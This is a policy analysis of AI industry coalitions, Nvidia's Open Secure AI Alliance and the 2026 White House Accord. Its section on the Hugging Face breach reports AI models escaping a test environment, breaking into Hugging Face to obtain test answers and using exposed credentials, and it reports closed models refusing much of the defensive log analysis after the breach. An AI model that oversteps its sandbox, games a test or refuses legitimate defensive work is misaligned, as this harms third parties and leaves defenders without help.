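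The Agentic AI Foundation's membership has grown quickly. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 146 members on 24 February and announced 97 of them as new that day, which implies about 49 before. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put the total at 190 in May. It was 305 on 22 October, after 60 organisations joined in a quarter. The February, May and October announcements name 29 new Gold members in all. At list prices, those 29 and the eight Platinum members would pay about $8.6 million, nearly three times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. The actual figure could differ, since some members may have negotiated discounts and the 29 exclude Gold members who joined at other times.

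At least three of the Gold members are Chinese. Huawei, which makes AI chips as well as phones and network equipment, and the computer maker Lenovo joined in February. Ant Group, a financial technology company that also releases its own models, joined in October. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore belong to the same foundation as Chinese AI developers, although both labs also belong to the Forum, which has warned Congress about foreign rivals copying American models. The two positions are compatible because the foundation publishes its standards, so Chinese members learn little beyond what is already public. Export controls also restrict public material much less than private exchanges. The labs gain from Huawei's membership if it helps Chinese agents and tools work with theirs.

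### Security as common ground

The Coalition for Secure AI brought many of these rivals together earlier. It launched on 18 July 2024 under OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body, to produce guidance and tools for building secure AI systems. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024), the top-tier "premier sponsors" were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal. The other founding members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Cisco and the model developer Cohere. The founding members therefore included three competing cloud providers, two chip makers and the two best-known independent labs.

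The sponsor list has since changed, with security firms making up more of it. In September 2024, the coalition added the consultancy EY and three security companies, Protect AI, Trend Micro and Zscaler, and had more than 30 partners (Coalition for Secure AI, 2024). By the following July it had more than 45 (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025). Meta became a premier sponsor in February 2026, and OASIS Open (2026) listed the others as EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Intel was not listed, though the list may be incomplete. With Meta's arrival, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had joined the coalition at some point.

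People from the sponsoring companies run it. When it started, David LaBianca, a senior director at Google, co-chaired the governing board, and by February 2026 Omar Santos of Cisco was a co-chair. A technical steering committee with members from universities and companies oversees the work.

Rivals have reason to cooperate on security because they often face the same attacks. MeriTalk listed model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, among the threats the coalition covers. The same injected instruction may work on several companies' models, and a corrupted software package can reach every cloud provider that installs it. A company gains little from keeping a basic defence to itself, and all companies lose sales if customers think AI is unsafe to install. LaBianca told SiliconANGLE (2024) that the coalition arose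 from a need for "democratizing the knowledge" required to deploy AI securely. Firms such as Zscaler and EY have a more direct interest, since they sell security products or advice to companies that follow such guidance.

A coalition's subject alone cannot explain its membership, however. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance is also about security, but StorageReview noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all missing when it launched. All three had joined the earlier Coalition for Secure AI. The difference is probably that Nvidia's alliance also promotes open models, while the Coalition for Secure AI does not ask members to take a position on them. The Agentic AI Foundation does not ask this either, and the closed labs have joined it even though its subject is not security. The AI Alliance made few demands on its members, but joining it meant siding with open development against closed labs.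 These firms seem to care more about a group's neutrality on open weights than about how much work membership involves.

### What open entry gains and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of open entry is wider adoption, which makes a protocol for AI agents more useful to each user. The Agentic AI Foundation's members already include JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Royal Bank of Canada, whose customers may soon use agents to make payments. Broad membership also gives an organization a better claim to represent more than its largest sponsors. NIST's presence strengthens that claim, even without a vote, because companies are used to treating its guidance as authoritative.

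The AI Alliance places weak obligations on its members. Under its governance rules, participation "does not commit any participant to use any specific technology", and the Alliance tells members so at formal meetings, partly to comply with competition law. Its requirements apply to projects, whose leaders must be open about how they make decisions and where code, data and money come from. Most of the resulting work must carry a permissive licence. If a member breaches the terms for a project that the Alliance supports, the Alliance can end its support or look for the "simplest, lowest friction remedy possible". The rules do not cover what members do with their own models, so a company could release a dangerous model and stay in good standing.

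Light obligations also make it easy to be a member in name only. Tapestry, the Alliance's largest project, has five active partners and three more due to join, out of more than 200 Alliance members. Others may well be active in smaller working groups. But the Alliance has little reason to remove an inactive member, which places no burden on it and still adds to its total. Meta's position shows how far a member can withdraw without an announcement.

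Paid tiers reduce this problem a little. A firm that has lost interest in the Agentic AI Foundation will probably stop paying, so the foundation's member list is a better sign of current interest than the list of a free alliance. But dues of $5,000 are small even for a start-up, and in return the company gets its name on the website and up to two blog posts a year. Some Silver members may regard the fee mainly as advertising.

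The number of bodies is also a drawback. In December 2023, PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* already noted a "sudden proliferation of committees and forums". By May 2026 there was so much guidance that the Coalition for Secure AI joined NIST and several security organisations in another group, MOSAIC, to make it consistent, according to Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). Open entry does not prevent duplication, since a firm that dislikes one body's priorities can easily help to start another.

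The biggest drawback of open entry is that it makes confidential information hard to share. The AI Alliance tells members never to bring such information into any project, discussion or event. This rule is sensible for a body with 200 organisations in 29 countries, but it prevents the private warnings that the Forum's six members can exchange.

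## What chip makers bring, and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia convened the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Unlike the AI Alliance, which started from a general belief in open development, Nvidia's alliance was a response to an emergency. Nvidia concluded from the break-in that defenders everywhere need open models, a position that also serves its business interest.

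### The breach at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To see their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters it uses in public products. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI has since shut the prototype down. Its review also found a few cases of its models using exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services.

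Hugging Face knew none of this when it responded. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI came forward. The disclosure described an automated intruder that took many thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had detected the intrusion.

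Staff then had to find out what the intruder had touched. The closed models they tried first blocked their requests, because the log of 17,000 events was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Two days after the alliance's launch, Fortune (2026) identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They had refused "a large part of that work", so presumably they did some of it.

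Later accounts have overstated GLM's role. Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face had used the model to contain the intrusion, and Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* credited open models with stopping the attack. By Hugging Face's own account, GLM analysed the log, while containment meant closing the security hole, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Log analysis is still a great help in an emergency because it shows defenders where to look. Hugging Face also drew a narrower lesson than Nvidia did. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

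OpenAI runs a trusted access programme for security teams and added Hugging Face to it after the breach. If a closed lab vets defenders before an emergency, the defenders may not need an open model to avoid refusals. But they would still have to send attack data, and perhaps stolen credentials, to an outside company. Hugging Face counted keeping that material in-house as a second benefit of GLM.

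### Who founded the alliance and who joined later

Press counts of the founders ranged from 27 to about 40. Raj named 37, which fall into these groups by main business:

| Main business | Number | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1 | Nvidia |
| Chip-design software | 2 | Cadence, Synopsys |
| Servers, storage and networks | 4 | Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), NetApp |
| Cloud services | 2 | Cloudflare, Microsoft |
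| Model development | 5 | Naver, Nous Research, Reflection, SpaceX, Thinking Machines |
| Tools and platforms for models and agents | 4 | Cognition, Hugging Face, LangChain, OpenClaw |
| Security | 3 | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, TrendAI |
| Business software and data | 11 | Adobe, Cloudera, Databricks, Elastic, IBM, Palantir, Red Hat, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Snowflake |
| Other industries | 4 | Capital One, DoorDash, Siemens, SK Telecom |
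| Non-profit | 1 | Linux Foundation |

Several founders could be listed elsewhere in the table. Microsoft and IBM train models, for example, and Naver runs a cloud business. However they are sorted, most use AI in their products or sell the equipment and software around it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were not among the founders.

Three of the absent firms, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had just signed the industry letter for open weights, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had co-written. Joining the alliance would have been awkward for OpenAI because Nvidia's main example was a breach that OpenAI's models had caused, and Google competes with Nvidia in chips. Meta's absence is the hardest to explain, because it has released open-weight models and its business does not depend on selling access to closed ones.

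The list in Nvidia's launch post now has 122 names, including the model developers Mistral and Cohere, the payments company Visa, and the chip makers Intel and Samsung Electronics. Amazon joined in August. The number of independent companies is a little lower, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Red Hat to IBM. Google is not listed, but it has a link to the alliance through Wiz, a listed cloud security company that it agreed to buy in 2025.

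Companies have continued to join the alliance under the Linux Foundation. GitLab, which sells tools for writing software, announced on 19 October that it had joined (*Building AI security in the open*, 2026). It wants its customers to be able to choose between closed and open models, and said it did not see the two as opposites. Ten days earlier, Tech.eu quoted Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, as saying that "hundreds and hundreds" of companies were waiting for approval. He had been asked why OpenAI was not a member, but did not say that OpenAI was among those waiting.

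Weatherford was also asked whether the alliance was only symbolic, since its members compete and might not share what they know. He conceded that market pressures would make some companies ask whether sharing was good for them, but pointed to the number of participants. That number is weak evidence of commitment because membership roughly tripled within about a week of the launch, as Asianet Newsable reported, and few companies can have planned serious contributions in that time.

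### What the members contribute

Nvidia's launch statement sets no conditions on how members train, test or release their own models, and members choose what to contribute. SAFE, the alliance's draft scheme for reporting incidents, is the project most likely to increase what is expected of members.

Most contributions are software for controlling AI agents. Nvidia listed two from Amazon: Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, and Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Software enforces Cedar rules regardless of the model's output, so an agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked still cannot reach a forbidden file. Microsoft offers PyRIT, which automates mock attacks on AI systems, and RAMPART, which turns past incidents into tests that rerun whenever the software changes. Nvidia's main contribution at launch was NOOA, a research framework that makes an agent's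 behaviour easier to test and trace.

CrowdStrike's work gives some support to the idea that defenders can manage with small open models. The company reported 96% accuracy when a version of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano wrote search queries for its log-analysis product. It also found that a specialised Nemotron Nano model beat much larger ones at sorting security alerts. CrowdStrike reported both results itself, and the first concerns its own product. If they hold up elsewhere, a hospital or a water company could run a useful defensive model without a large data centre.

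Much of this material is older than the alliance. Amazon released Cedar in 2023, and Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights without letting them carry hidden code, but it had offered the format to a different body, the PyTorch Foundation. Collecting these tools in one place helps defenders find them, but the alliance had little to do with creating them. Some other contributions are only promises, such as SpaceXAI's plan to publish the weights of its Grok models, for which the launch statement gave no date.

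### The case against limits on open models

Nvidia wants the alliance to influence law as well as software. Weatherford said there was a lot of talk in the White House and Congress about regulating closed and open models, and that Nvidia was "trying to get in front of this conversation". Engadget noted reports at the time that the Trump administration was considering a broad ban on Chinese open models that would have covered GLM 5.2.

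Nvidia argued in its launch statement that keeping weights closed does not remove the risk of misuse, because determined attackers will still look for powerful AI or find ways to exploit it. It said blanket limits on open models would hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders would depend on a few closed providers. Nvidia asked governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools.

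The argument is weakest on attackers. A risk can exist in both open-weight and closed models and still be much larger in one. The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's log analysis would also have blocked many attackers who sent the same commands. Determined, well-funded groups may get around them, but less skilled attackers are more likely to give up or make mistakes. An equally capable open-weight model removes that obstacle for everyone.

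The breach supports both sides. The models that caused it were closed, so keeping weights secret does not prevent harm. However, their developer had deliberately reduced their safeguards at the time, and anyone with the skill can do the same to an open-weight model. OpenAI could also withdraw its prototype afterwards, which is impossible once weights are public.

A better argument for openness is that defenders may gain more than attackers from the same model. Hugging Face had the full log of the intrusion and could give all of it to GLM. A company also has its own source code, which most attackers lack, and can search it for flaws before anyone else does. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that White House AI adviser David Sacks claimed the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. But this advantage depends on defenders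 having staff and hardware, and on repairs reaching users quickly. Many organisations would face stronger attackers without being able to defend themselves any better.

The alliance's tools do little about deliberate misuse. Mistral contributed Shieldstral, a model that screens text and images for unsafe content, and Nvidia offers similar guardrails. These protect an honest company that deploys an open model, but a malicious user running a private copy can leave them out. Cognition reported that further training can reduce the security risks in models derived from open ones, but someone else can undo that training.

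Nvidia objected to blanket restrictions but called for "clear rules against malicious misuse" and rigorous evaluation. A law requiring tests before the release of the most capable open-weight models might therefore be compatible with its position. The launch statement did not specify who should run such evaluations, or whether a developer should hold back a model that did badly.

Sacks gave a harsher account of the other side's motives, writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". That claim does not fit well with OpenAI signing the letter for open weights a week later. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want limits on open weights, but it could also sincerely believe they are dangerous. The same caution applies to judging Nvidia's motives.

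### Why Nvidia wants more open models

Models and processors are complements, products that people use together, so when one becomes cheaper, people want more of the other. A company that downloads a free model has more money left for computing, and that computing will probably run on Nvidia's chips. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small firm without expensive hardware could do a similar analysis. Another replied that four "sparks" would run GLM 5.2, apparently meaning Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers.

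Closed models run on Nvidia's chips too, and the company has financially backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models mainly change who buys the chips. A few giant customers can bargain or switch to other suppliers. Google already designs processors with Broadcom, and AMD has struck billion-dollar deals with several labs and cloud companies, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Thousands of smaller customers would have less bargaining power and fewer engineers to adapt their software to another chip. A market with many capable open models would probably make Nvidia less dependent on a few labs.

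Some members' tools also depend on Nvidia's software. Cisco built its agent controls on OpenShell, Nvidia's program for restricting what an agent can see and do, and Okta is preparing sample code for agents that run in OpenShell. In March 2026, before the alliance, Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition to develop open frontier models, with support from Mistral, Perplexity and the coding company Cursor.

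Nvidia made its largest move on 3 September, the day after the Linux Foundation announced that it would take over the alliance. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that Nvidia would buy the company for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. Huang promised that the site would support every chip and cloud, and that no one would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* pointed to a commercial motive, since Nvidia has most of the AI hardware market and wants demand to grow.

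The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Yet Huang says Delangue proposed the sale. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. It would then own the company whose emergency is the best evidence for the alliance it convened. Hugging Face published its account of that emergency seven weeks before the deal, so the sale doesn't weaken the evidence, but anything the company now adds in support of the alliance deserves less weight.

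Nvidia has also done things that one would not expect from self-interest alone. In November it donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, giving up control of a tool that other members build on. It also agreed to work with Google to connect OpenShell to Google's agent software. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* even lists more competition in chips among the benefits of open models. A company so far ahead gives up little by doing these things, and a widely used free tool can still bring in customers. But the donation will be hard to reverse if Nvidia's priorities change.

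Nvidia's support for open weights may soon change. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* reports that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. He had been the industry's best-known advocate of open weights, and his successors will have the same commercial interest in them but may not share his enthusiasm. The Linux Foundation controls the alliance, which should help it survive if Nvidia loses interest.

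### AMD and Intel as challengers

Nvidia, AMD and Intel all stand to gain when more people run their own models, but AMD and Intel, as Nvidia's challengers, gain only if those models run well on their chips. That made the AI Alliance's plan for shared accelerator software more attractive to them than to Nvidia.

Nvidia's alliance suits the market leader better, because the alliance's tools mostly concern agents and security and it does not address which chip runs the model. Intel nevertheless joined after the launch. It is a less direct rival to Nvidia than it was in 2023, since Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in it. Intel also sells general-purpose processors that work beside Nvidia's accelerators in many servers, so it can profit from Nvidia's growth.

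AMD is not among the alliance's 122 names. It may see little reason to join a group that its largest competitor created, although the move to the Linux Foundation weakens that objection. AMD probably has more at stake in the Hugging Face deal. If Hugging Face made models easier to run on Nvidia's chips than on others, even without requiring Nvidia's, AMD would benefit less from open models. Huang's promise covers that case only in general terms.

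### What only a chip maker could offer

Most of Nvidia's contributions are software that a security company or a lab could have written. But a chip maker also controls the supply of processors, keeps records of who bought them and decides what goes into the hardware. These advantages matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because once weights are public, hardware is one of the few places where anyone could detect or prevent misuse. Nvidia, the leading champion of open weights, could therefore do more than most companies to address misuse, the main drawback of open weights.

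Control over supply is the strongest of these powers but probably the hardest to use. Nvidia could in principle sell first to developers that test their models carefully, or refuse to sell to those that do not. But the Justice Department is already asking whether Nvidia has put pressure on its customers, and a safety condition would be hard to tell apart from a commercial one. If several chip makers agreed on such a condition inside a coalition, they could face an antitrust case for acting as a cartel. A government could impose the same condition with less legal risk.

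Sales records raise fewer problems. Training a frontier model takes many accelerators, so a list of large buyers would help a government or an auditor see who might be training one. A chip maker's own records are incomplete because server companies and cloud providers resell or rent out much of what it produces. Four of the alliance's founders, Nvidia, Dell, HPE and Microsoft, could together trace many processors from the factory to the customer. None of the contributions Nvidia listed in July and August does this. To combine their records, members would also have to disclose customers' names to competitors or find a neutral body to hold the data.

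Hardware controls could take several forms. A chip can hold a secret key that proves its identity and show an outside party which software it is running, a process called attestation. Attestation could one day let a lab prove that it had trained a model as it claimed, although nobody has shown that this works reliably across tens of thousands of chips. A chip could also report its approximate location, which would help catch smuggled processors. The most intrusive controls would limit what a chip can do without a valid licence, or let someone disable it remotely.

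In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly opposed kill switches and hidden access in chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit them. This is a serious objection, and it fits the alliance's own warnings about single points of failure. It also suits Nvidia commercially, since foreign buyers would hesitate to buy a processor that an American firm or agency could turn off. Nvidia has been more open to tools that the owner controls. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show a chip's location. Customers could choose whether to install it, so smugglers presumably would not.

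The alliance's plans include hardware identity, Virtualization Review reported. Hardware identity can use the same technology as attestation, but here it would help the machine's owner check that no one has tampered with it, whereas controls against misuse would have to work against the owner's wishes.

In its launch statement, the alliance asked policymakers for money and favourable rules but asked nothing of chip makers. None of the Frontier Model Forum's five workstreams is about hardware controls. A coalition may have raised these privately or in a less prominent document. The Forum could begin work on them without Nvidia, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators and run them in their own data centres. They could test attestation there first and show an auditor the results. For the tests to cover open-weight models that people run on Nvidia's chips elsewhere, Nvidia would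 have to take part.

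## The White House Accord and the planned standards authority

When Nvidia launched its alliance, it set no conditions on how members train or test their models, but two months later Huang accepted some for Nvidia itself. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from five other companies. Five days earlier, The Information had reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards authority. Both projects followed an argument that summer over whether the United States should have an AI regulator. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, played a large part in that argument.

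### The regulator Washington considered

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wrote that most of the money would have to come from industry because the testers would need first-rate technical staff and a great deal of computing power, The Straits Times reported.

Hassabis took FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, as his model. According to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian retelling of Politico's reporting, FINRA oversees more than 3,000 financial firms, which help fund it and have representatives on its board. FINRA has little say over new investment products, but White House officials wanted the AI body to test new models for dangers before wide release, which is closer to a drug regulator's job.

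In mid-August officials presented a version of the plan to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump phoned Zuckerberg on 17 August. A senior official who knew about the call told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said that Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change course and had only argued that any appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. Both accounts may be accurate, since a regulator run by people who dislike regulation would pose little threat to Meta. The proposal was still under consideration on 4 September, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026).

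Officials were also considering a looser option from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic account of the same Politico report, compares it to the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group behind the voluntary age ratings for American films. Musk supported Sacks's idea. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) points out that industry would be in charge under either option. A body modeled on FINRA would still have had a federal agency overseeing it.

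The draft order for a regulator then stalled. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This condition helped the plan's opponents, because a large company could block a regulator by disagreeing.

### Zuckerberg's draft

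The Accord began with a conversation at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) broke the story, and NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) retold it. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the main AI companies could all accept before their next meeting with Trump. He sent round a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped win over other companies.

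Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, counted three sources for Semafor's account and five for Politico's, which called Zuckerberg the chief architect of the accord. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. All the sources are anonymous, but the two newsrooms agree on the main facts, so the account is probably right.

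Within six weeks, Zuckerberg had gone from objecting to a regulator to drafting the voluntary text that the White House adopted. This doesn't prove that he meant the Accord as a substitute for a regulator, and he told reporters that it was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". But a text that every large company could accept was likely to be milder than the plan Hassabis had proposed. Trump, at least, seems to have been content to leave it there, since he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

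"Superintelligence" in the title means AI in general, because on the day of the signing Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". People in the field usually use the term for a machine far more capable than any human. The order also called for a federal definition of the term within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

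### The four layers

The published document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. Trump signed it too, although the commitments fall on the companies. A company that trains and deploys frontier models promises to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Infosecurity Magazine set out as follows:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and it ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
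2. **An internal checking team.** Staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems they find.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent board committee.** Directors oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they have identified.

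The promise about hacking is a response to recent incidents at three companies, which make up half of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The Accord's structure closely resembles the way a listed company checks its accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But it lacks the common standards that financial auditors work to and the threat of prosecution for companies that hide bad results. Business Standard noted that the signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method. One company might hire a specialist laboratory to attack its models for months while another pays a consultancy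 to confirm that the right documents exist, and both could claim to have complied.

The signatories must fix the problems that their checkers find, but the four layers do not require them to hold a model back in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum's entry test is stricter, since an applicant must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release.

The Accord sets no penalties and had no timetable when the companies signed it. It leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories promised to adopt them whether or not that happens. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are, and adds that the controls do not appear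 to cover the wider industry.

### Who signed and who only attended

Six people signed for companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. All were chief executives except Brockman, who is OpenAI's president. The White House's later statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

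The Hindustan Times lists several people who attended the lunch but did not sign, including Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive; Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder; Lisa Su, who runs AMD; and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The newspaper gave no reasons. Apple was not represented at the lunch.

Microsoft and Amazon, the two firms whose main AI business is cloud computing, have not signed the Accord, although both train models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Google is the only large cloud provider that has signed. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to control their own models, but Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds also give customers access to those models, have promised nothing under the Accord.

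The Accord's four layers concern a company's models, so Nvidia has to monitor and audit the models it trains, but the Accord places no conditions on who buys Nvidia's processors. Nvidia's promises seem to bind the company and not only Huang, who signed them, since it still took part in the next meeting of signatories after he resigned in November.

### The dates set in December

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies. They agreed on a short timetable, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026).

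| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

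The timetable addresses one early criticism of the Accord and is fairly demanding for any company starting from nothing. Its order is a little odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards have to exist. Unless a company adopts its standards early, the auditor will have little to audit against at first. The standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own.

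Outsiders will find it hard to tell who has met the deadlines. A company has to announce its process for controls, but it could form a team, hire an auditor and convene a committee without publishing anything. None of the four milestones requires a company to complete or publish an audit. The commitment on the board committee is also worded more softly than the rest, since the companies only "will aim to" have it meet.

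The promises are voluntary, but a federal agency could give them some legal force. Baker Botts reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. He is also vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. Under US consumer law, a company that breaks a public promise can face a charge of deception. Such a charge would be hard to prove over commitments as general as the Accord's, but easier against a company that announced an auditor and never hired one.

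### The same firms on earlier pledges

Companies made similar promises at the White House in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments included security testing before release and protecting model weights. Eight more firms followed that September, and The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* listed them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

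Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few others, including Nvidia, joined later. The companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The table compares the main firms across the three pledges.

| Firm | White House commitments, 2023-24 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
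|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Joined later | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | Attended only |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Attended only |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | Attended only |
| AMD | No | No | Attended only |
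| Cohere | September 2023 | Yes | No |
| IBM | September 2023 | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No |

Five firms have signed the Accord and both earlier pledges: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft signed the earlier two, so their absence from the Accord is a change. AMD has signed none of the three.

The Seoul list is also the only sizeable international one. It includes Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes GLM 5.2, the model Hugging Face used to analyse the July break-in. The Accord's six signatories are all American. A foreign developer could adopt the four layers on its own, but it would not take part in the signatories' regular meetings.

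The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 have no list of signatories. Companies helped draft the text but did not sign it, and executives from six AI firms attended the launch. Attendance reveals little, as it did at the White House lunch, which Nadella and Bezos attended. A company that helped draft the principles has perhaps shown more interest than a guest, but it has not promised anything that a customer or journalist could later hold it to.

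### What the standards authority would do

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later and credited the idea to Hassabis.

That month a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's wider call for a slower pace. Trump dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes", and Huang called them irresponsible. A plan for federal oversight therefore needed support from an administration openly sceptical of its premise.

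By Asianet Newsable's account, the planned authority would have four main functions:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for how developers report safety and security incidents
- defining what the labs' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice
- setting the qualifications for independent auditors of models and labs

The working group has not decided whether the authority should also test models. The US Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some in the group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the authority to run additional evaluations. The authority's tests might well be better funded than CAISI's. But developers would be paying for tests of their own products, and without a federal agency above the authority, nobody outside the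 industry could order a second evaluation.

Defining what the commitments mean in practice may be the most useful of these functions. The firms promised in 2023, 2024 and 2026 to test their models, but each has largely decided for itself what counts as a test. A shared definition would let an outsider compare two labs, which is difficult now.

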